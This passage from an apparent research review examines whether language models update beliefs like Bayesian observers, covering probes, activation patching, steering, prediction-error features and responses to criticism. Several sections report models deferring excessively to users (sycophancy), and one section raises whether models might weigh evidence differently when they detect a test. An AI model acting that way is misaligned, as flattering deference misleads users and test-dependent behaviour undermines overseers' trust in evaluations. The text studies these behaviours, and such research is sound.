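Sobotka and colleagues then tested whether the models used the decoded beliefs. The models would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games if they had chosen the best response to these beliefs. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The researchers also pushed the models' activity towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, the models' choices then moved closer to those they would make against such an opponent.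 For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the figure was about 50%.

A belief inferred from choices can thus differ from both the belief a model states and the one a probe finds. A fit to Llama's choices might show low choice sharpness or poor memory even though the network contains an accurate estimate of the opponent. In one comparison, the larger models chose best when the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen moves directly from the record and the payoffs, without forming a view of the opponent's type. Choosing this way would be a strategic version of the weighted average.

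The researchers trained the probes to predict the truth, so the "internal belief" a probe finds is the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract. The model may act on a different estimate. The researchers define belief this way deliberately and point out that philosophers and psychologists use the word differently.

### Changing the activity

To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network. The standard method is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies the activations at one location from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if the copied activations restore a correct answer, this is causal evidence that they carry information the model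 needs.

Patching can also find where a model holds information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used it to study how models plan rhymes in couplets. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the last word of the first line strongly affected the rhyme in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching at the line break became effective around the same layer, and at layer 33 it produced the other prompt's rhyme in 63% of cases. A variable's location can therefore change from layer to layer, so a failed patch in one place doesn't show that the variable is missing.

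Patching also needs a good control. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes recovered the direction of cause and effect from the models' activity with at least 94% accuracy, and the models answered almost perfectly when the options were A and B. But they often got the same questions wrong when the options were yes and no. For 42 wrong answers, the study replaced the activity at the last token with activity from a question the model had answered correctly. This fixed 57% of the answers, but activity from a random other question fixed 31%. All the selected answers were wrong and there were only two options, so almost any disturbance would correct some of them.

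Correlational methods cannot replace such experiments. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. Ranking the components of these networks by their direct contribution to the score did not predict which ones mattered when Nadaf intervened on them, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03.

The intervention study closest to the distorted Bayesian observer is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They changed models' behaviour in two ways. The first was to put up to 128 examples in the prompt in which a speaker answered yes-or-no questions the way a certain personality would, such as a narcissist. The second was activation steering. They calculated the average activity for answers that fit the personality, subtracted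 the average for answers that don't, and added a multiple of this difference to one layer. They then predicted the model's answers with this equation:

log-odds of an answer that fits the personality = starting log-odds + a × steering strength + g × (number of examples)^q

The starting log-odds, a, g and q are all fitted. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the steering term as a change in the prior and the last term as accumulated evidence. The power q is below 1, so each extra example adds less evidence than the one before, which resembles the falling slopes that Sobotka and colleagues found. A Bayesian who treated the examples as independent and equally informative would have a q of 1.

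For example, suppose the starting log-odds are −4, g is 1 and q is 0.5. Without steering, the two answers become equally likely after 16 examples, since the square root of 16 is 4. Adding 1 to the log-odds by steering lowers this to 9 examples, and subtracting 1 raises it to 25. Near the crossover, a little steering or a few examples can therefore change the behaviour abruptly.

The equation predicted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B at steering strengths that were not used in the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personalities. It also predicted the number of examples at the crossover, with a correlation of 0.97. Because half the questions called for "yes" and half for "no", steering can't have worked by making one word more likely.

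This is stronger evidence than decoding, since the researchers changed the activity and the behaviour followed a simple equation. But it doesn't show that steering changes a prior. A constant added to the log-odds has the same effect whether it is added before the evidence or just before the answer, so a change in how the model responds would explain the results equally well. Researchers could test between these explanations by comparing steering only while the model processes the text before the examples with steering only at the final token. If the model applies a prior weight below 1 at each update, as Kawada and Kellis found, the effect of early steering should fade as examples accumulate.

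The additive pattern also holds only under some conditions. Steering stopped having the predicted effect when it was too strong, usually worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. The fits used averages over many questions, and every example in the main experiments supported the same personality, so the fits can't show how a model weighs conflicting evidence.

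### Temporal-difference signals

The most direct search for a fitted learning variable is by Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They looked for temporal-difference errors, which extend the prediction error to tasks where one choice leads to another:

error = reward + γ × value of the best next option − old value

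The discount γ sets how much future rewards count. Q-learning is a delta rule that uses the temporal-difference error, and with γ at 0 it becomes the Rescorla-Wagner model.

In Demircan and colleagues' first task, Llama 3 70B chose left or right to reach one of two places, neither of which gave a reward, and then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds each. Q-learning fitted its choices best, with a log-likelihood 135 higher than the Rescorla-Wagner version's. A rule based only on repetition did worse than chance. Demircan and colleagues did not fit a rule that combined learning with repetition, though they suggest this as a natural extension.

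They trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a larger set. The activation of one feature in layer 34 correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learning model. This activation rose sharply when Llama reached an unexpected place or received an unexpected reward.

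Demircan and colleagues then set this feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned less, and its choices became less like Q-learning. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer didn't make the choices less like Q-learning. Holding the error feature at −10 weakened the signals for value and error in later layers.

Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program on a grid. Switching off four error features made its predictions worse, while switching off control features made little difference. In the other, it predicted the next place in a random walk through a network of places, with no rewards. Its features matched the errors of a temporal-difference learner (a correlation of 0.60) better than the surprise of a learner that only counts transitions (0.18). Switching off the best-matching feature lowered its accuracy from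 24.3% to 18.9%.

Llama contains signals that resemble prediction errors, and its choices depend on them. It is less certain that Llama learns by using these errors to update values. The best-matching feature in all 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, which accounts for about a third of the error's variation. The control features may have been unimportant to begin with, since a feature that is almost never active will not correlate with the error. The network could also compute a prediction error without updating any values. At each payout, it could calculate the weighted average of earlier payouts, subtract it from the new one, and use the difference for something else, such as detecting that the game has changed.

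In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) later ran causal tests on a related idea. They looked for "value neurons", which predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem, and for other neurons that track how the chance of success changes as the model reasons. "Value" here means the chance of a correct answer, not a payout learned from the prompt.

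Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while silencing random neurons changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 left factual recall largely unaffected. They call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity.

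The drop to 1.2% accuracy is so large that it suggests these neurons do more than estimate success. A model with a wrong estimate of its chances of success might stop early or check the wrong step, but it should still be able to do arithmetic. To support the fitted rule, an intervention on one of its variables should produce the particular change the rule predicts, rather than general damage.

### What would count as finding the variable

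Suppose a researcher has fitted a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 and a choice sharpness of 10 to an open-weight model choosing between two machines. Showing that the network contains the rule's value would require three results.

The first is a direction in the network's activity that encodes a machine's value in new games. The direction has to predict that value better than the latest payout, the upcoming choice or a probe on the raw record can.

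Next, changing the activity along that direction should change the choice by the predicted amount. Raising a machine's value by 0.2 should raise the log-odds of choosing it by 10 × 0.2, or 2, without fitting any new parameters. An equally large change in a random direction should affect the choice much less. Changing the value should also leave the model's other abilities intact.

The last test checks whether the network updates a running value after each payout or recomputes a weighted average of the payouts at every choice. The researcher raises the value by 0.2 right after the machine's fifth payout, leaves the payouts in the prompt unchanged, and lets the game continue. If the network updates a running value, the change should persist and be multiplied by 0.7 with each further play of that machine. If it recomputes the average, the change should not affect later choices.

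| Change | Effect on log-odds, running value | Effect on log-odds, fresh average |
|---|---|---|
| Value raised by 0.2 just before the choice | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value raised by 0.2 after the fifth payout, one more play before the choice | 1.4 | 0 |
| Value raised by 0.2 after the fifth payout, three more plays before the choice | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fifth payout itself raised by 0.67 in the prompt, one more play before the choice | 1.4 | 1.4 |

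Both accounts predict the same effect in the last row, which shows why experiments on the prompt can't distinguish between them. An effect of 0.7 in the second row would suggest that each account is partly right about what the network does.

None of the experiments described above includes the test over time. Demircan and colleagues come closest to the other tests. They showed that removing a signal makes choices less like Q-learning, but they did not show that adding a given amount of it moves a value by a given amount. If a model passed the first two tests and failed the last, the fitted rule would be right about which quantity drives the choice but wrong about how the network obtains it. In Marr's terms, the rule would describe a representation the model uses but not the algorithm.

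## Judging responses to criticism, pressure and new data

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, a user says the other option is right, and the model switches. This could be deference or a sensible response to good information, depending on how often such users are right. If they are right 70% of the time, the probability that the model's answer is correct falls to 63%, and the model should keep its answer with less confidence. If they are right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 31%, and the model should switch. A test that only counts switches treats both cases alike. Comparing the model with a Bayesian observer distinguishes them, because the observer's update shows how much the objection should change the model's confidence.

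### Advice that contradicts the model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, with objections of known reliability. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and read its confidence from the token probabilities. They then told Gemma what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or hid it behind "xx", which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

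The ideal observer uses Gemma's initial confidence as the prior and the adviser's stated accuracy as the likelihood. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it moved the ideal observer's, and supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. Gemma changed its answer in 85% of trials with opposing advice.

An ideal observer switches only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

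| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed and its own confidence was below 0.77. In log-odds, a straight line through Gemma's three switching points has a slope of about 2.3 and a constant of about 1.3. This looks like a high evidence weight plus a fixed penalty for being contradicted, though three points can't establish the form of the rule.

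The gap between 2.58 and 1.10 exaggerates the asymmetry, because these are ratios of changes in probability. For example, suppose an observer gives all advice an evidence weight of 2, starts with a belief of 0.9, and hears from an adviser who is 80% accurate. Opposing advice lowers its belief to 0.36, compared with 0.69 under Bayes' rule, and supporting advice raises it to 0.993, compared with 0.973. The observer weights both kinds of advice equally, but the ratios are 2.60 and 1.28 because its belief has little room to rise above 0.9. Some real asymmetry probably remains, since a regression with separate weights for opposing and supporting advice predicted Gemma's answers better than simpler versions did.

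### The pull of a visible answer

The effect was the opposite when Gemma was shown its first answer. In that condition, it changed its answer in 39% of trials with opposing advice, and never when the adviser agreed or gave no answer. The table shows how far, on average, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal observer's.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
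|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma could see its first answer, as in an ordinary conversation, its response to opposing advice was nearly right on average, but only because two large errors cancelled out. After subtracting the boost from the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma moved 2.0 times as far as it should have.

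They ruled out some simple explanations for the boost. When they planted a wrong answer to an easy question about even numbers, Gemma corrected it in about three quarters of trials, so it wasn't just copying. The boost was equally strong when the questions were about invented cities and the prompt contained all the facts Gemma needed, so it did not arise because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. The boost disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. Bandit prompts list the model's own choices too, so the same effect may contribute to the rigid choices in bandit games.

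### Is the user special?

Many questions, such as whether an action was moral or how a negotiation will end, have no agreed answer, and nobody can say how accurate the user is. For these questions, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) calculated the Bayesian posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods, as Vitali and Banaji did.

Atwell and colleagues then asked for the posterior again, adding that either a named stranger or the user believed in the outcome. A stranger's opinion is also evidence, so they measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as the extra shift when the opinion was the user's. These are the shifts in log-odds for single stated probabilities:

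| Model | Stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A log-odds shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.76, while a shift of 0.07 raises it to 0.52. Treating the extra shift as sycophancy assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger does, which is doubtful when the question is about the user's own negotiation.

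The user's opinion barely changed the average distance from the Bayesian posterior, which was 0.306 without the opinion and 0.309 with it. The opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far and usually reduced the error when the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as right for the wrong reason. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, since raising an answer that is already too high must increase its error. The Bayesian posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, so even a justified response to that opinion can count as an error.

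*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that newer models also respond to who is speaking. The researchers added a claim supporting a wrong answer to questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude models had answered correctly. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but followed an expert or a reference work far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

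The models that resisted users most also resisted reliable sources. In a set where half the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates don't show which model weighed the claims better, although Opus 5 looks much better on sycophancy alone. Shapira and colleagues would have needed each model's initial confidence to judge that, because a model that is 99% sure should keep its answer when a source with a likelihood ratio of 20 disagrees.

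### Tests that need no likelihoods

An ideal observer requires likelihoods, whether the researcher states them or the model supplies them. There is a weaker test that doesn't. For a Bayesian, the expected future belief equals the present belief:

average of the possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities = belief now

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. An observer who expected its belief to rise would already have a reason to raise it. For example, after one red ball from the earlier urns, the belief in the red-rich urn is 0.70. The next ball will be red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. A red ball would raise the belief to 0.845 and a blue one would lower it to 0.5. The expected belief after the next ball is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5, which is again 0.70.

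The slope test regresses each change in belief on the belief before it. A Bayesian has a slope of zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which suggests that earlier evidence moved them too far. A positive slope means that beliefs keep moving in the direction they already lean, which researchers call entrenchment.

The excess-movement test, from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in the belief p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Beliefs that swing back and forth without settling show excess movement.

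The table applies both tests to the second ball, for observers with different evidence weights.

| Evidence weight | Belief after one red ball | Average belief after the next ball | Slope | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.771 | −0.21 | 0.059 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.616 | +0.11 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The last observer counts as entrenched, although it isn't especially attached to its view. Its belief keeps rising because it updated too little on the first ball.

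Passing both tests proves little, since a model that never updates its beliefs would pass them. The tests also require evidence to arrive as often as it naturally would. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the adviser disagreed on a fixed schedule regardless of the correct answer, so even a perfect updater's confidence would have fallen predictably in those trials.

### Over-reaction to experimental results

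*Martingale Score* (2025) applied the slope test to language models, comparing the belief a model states immediately with its belief after extended reasoning or new evidence. It found entrenchment in tasks such as forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) found the opposite when models had to learn from experiments. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction or the best variant of a protein. In each of ten rounds, they chose a small batch of experiments and received the results from a published dataset. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best combination.

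The slope was negative and there was excess movement in every round, so the models over-reacted to the results. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

These figures include a correction for noise in the measured beliefs, which otherwise biases the slope downwards. The study simulated a perfect Bayesian and added noise to its reported beliefs. The usual method gave a slope of −0.035, which wrongly indicates over-reaction, while the corrected method gave 0.002. The correction uses the previous round's belief as an instrument, like the second report of a prior in Grether's regression. Since noise lowers the slope, it can't explain the entrenchment reported in *Martingale Score*, which may have been underestimated.

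The correction assumes that GPT-5-mini's errors are independent from round to round. If the errors lasted a few rounds and then faded, the corrected slope would still be too negative. Overconfident priors could also make the slope negative, because even a perfect updater that starts out too sure of wrong ideas will revise them in a predictable direction. But the models over-reacted just as much when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated words such as car brands and birds, which left them little basis for strong priors.

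The models also kept proposing experiments close to those already in the prompt, even though 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploring. They explored more when they had no list of results and could learn from the data only through a statistical tool, but better exploration did not reliably lead to better results.

### Drift without new evidence

If a model receives no new evidence, its belief shouldn't change on average. In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. The researchers calculated the exact probability of each option from the token probabilities. Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

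On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but the beliefs it settled on after this procedure were right only 50% of the time. Adding five of its independent answers to the prompt beforehand reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

A model's average probabilities can also stay stable when its earlier answers influence it too much. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, draws its first answer from those probabilities, and then repeats that answer forever. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities stay at 70% and 30%, so the model passes the martingale test, even though each run ends in complete certainty without any evidence. Comparing runs where the model can and can't see its first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would reveal this influence.

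### Evidence from other agents

When several agents share their beliefs, each must decide how much weight to give the others' beliefs. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues) compared networks of 12 and 23 copies of gpt-oss-120b with a standard model of social learning. The agents had to identify a film, such as Pulp Fiction, from descriptive tags. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a private tag and updated its belief, then saw its neighbours' beliefs and revised its own.

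In the social-learning model, each agent applies Bayes' rule to its tag and then averages its log-odds with its neighbours'. Firsova and colleagues got the likelihoods by asking the language model what each tag suggested on its own, and assumed agents trusted all neighbours equally. The predictions stayed close to the agents' beliefs throughout, and both networks identified the right film.

An agent can follow this rule and still weigh other agents' evidence incorrectly. If three agents with independent evidence each have a belief of 0.8, averaging leaves them at 0.8, but combining their evidence, starting from a prior of 0.5, gives 0.985. If they had all seen the same evidence, 0.8 would be right. Firsova and colleagues did not test other averaging rules. Some tags in their larger network were misleading, but no agent persistently reported false beliefs. A rule that gives all neighbours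 equal weight would be vulnerable to such an agent.

### Do the weights carry over?

A fitted weight would be most useful if it predicted how a language model behaves in untested situations. The best evidence that it can comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who fitted a regression to Gemma's responses to advice on four-option factual questions. The same regression closely predicted Gemma's responses to advice on mathematics problems, but the language model and the style of advice were the same in both cases.

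Small changes in method can make a large difference to the results. For Llama 3.2 3B, Atwell and colleagues found an extra shift of 0.62 when the user "believes" something and 0.86 when the user is "pretty sure". For Llama 3.2 1B, the shift was 1.16 with a single stated probability but 0.35 with five sampled ones. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that models' bias towards their own choices varied greatly with how the prompt was constructed and might be weaker in larger models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. A weight fitted to token probabilities may therefore not apply to stated confidence.

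None of these studies tested whether a weight fitted to one version of a model predicts the behaviour of the next. The large gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two models from the same company and generation, suggests that each new model needs its own fit.

### Could the model recognise the test?

A model might weigh evidence more carefully when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use. The prompts in these experiments would be easy to recognise as tests, since users rarely state their accuracy as a percentage. None of the studies varied whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

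Shapira and colleagues gave models a user's false claim and told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The claim had about the same influence in both cases, which suggests that the models weren't agreeing just to please a reader. But both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, so a model could have recognised both as tests. A more informative experiment would put the same objection, from an equally reliable person, into a formal test and a realistic conversation, and compare the fitted weights.

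### Training on the measure

Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at using evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave up a correct answer when a user merely disagreed, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence. They then trained models either to resist pressure alone or to resist pressure and also correct wrong answers when given evidence. The table shows how these rates changed for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

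| Questions | Resistance training: gives way | Resistance training: uses evidence | Joint training: gives way | Joint training: uses evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Joint training worked much better for Llama, except on numerical reasoning. Qwen3 8B had rarely given way before, and joint training made it do so more often on three of the four sets. The two abilities also seem to share parts of the network. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, using only examples of deference to users to choose which ones. The models then deferred less, but they accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

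A model that is only 55% sure should yield to a user who is usually right, so the ideal rate of giving way to disagreement is above zero. Training towards a Bayesian reference allows for this in principle. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its answers best matched its own Bayesian posteriors. This reduced its average error, and the extra shift for a user's opinion over a stranger's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, which accounts for most of that fall. The total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, and on a second readout, which used five sampled answers, it rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Another method, which trained the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers, reduced the total effect on both readouts.

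A model can also get a perfect consistency score without ever changing its beliefs. If it rates all evidence as uninformative, its unchanged beliefs match its own Bayesian posterior exactly, much like the uniform model that got a perfect score on the first measure by Imran and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues trained models directly to reduce drift on common-sense questions, and drift also fell on other question sets. The effect on calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) was mixed. On one set of science questions, Llama's calibration error was 0.125 when the model was asked directly. After training, the error was 0.194 with one of the model's own answers in the prompt and 0.085 with five. Kim and colleagues conclude that internal consistency doesn't guarantee good calibration.

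There is better evidence that the training by Qiu and colleagues produced a general improvement, because models that learned to imitate a Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations also got better at recommending hotels and products. A comparable test for criticism would train a model on objections from sources with certain levels of accuracy, then test it on sources with other levels, using new wording and subjects. If the model had learned to weigh objections, it should give up more wrong answers when reliable sources object and keep more right ones when unreliable sources do.
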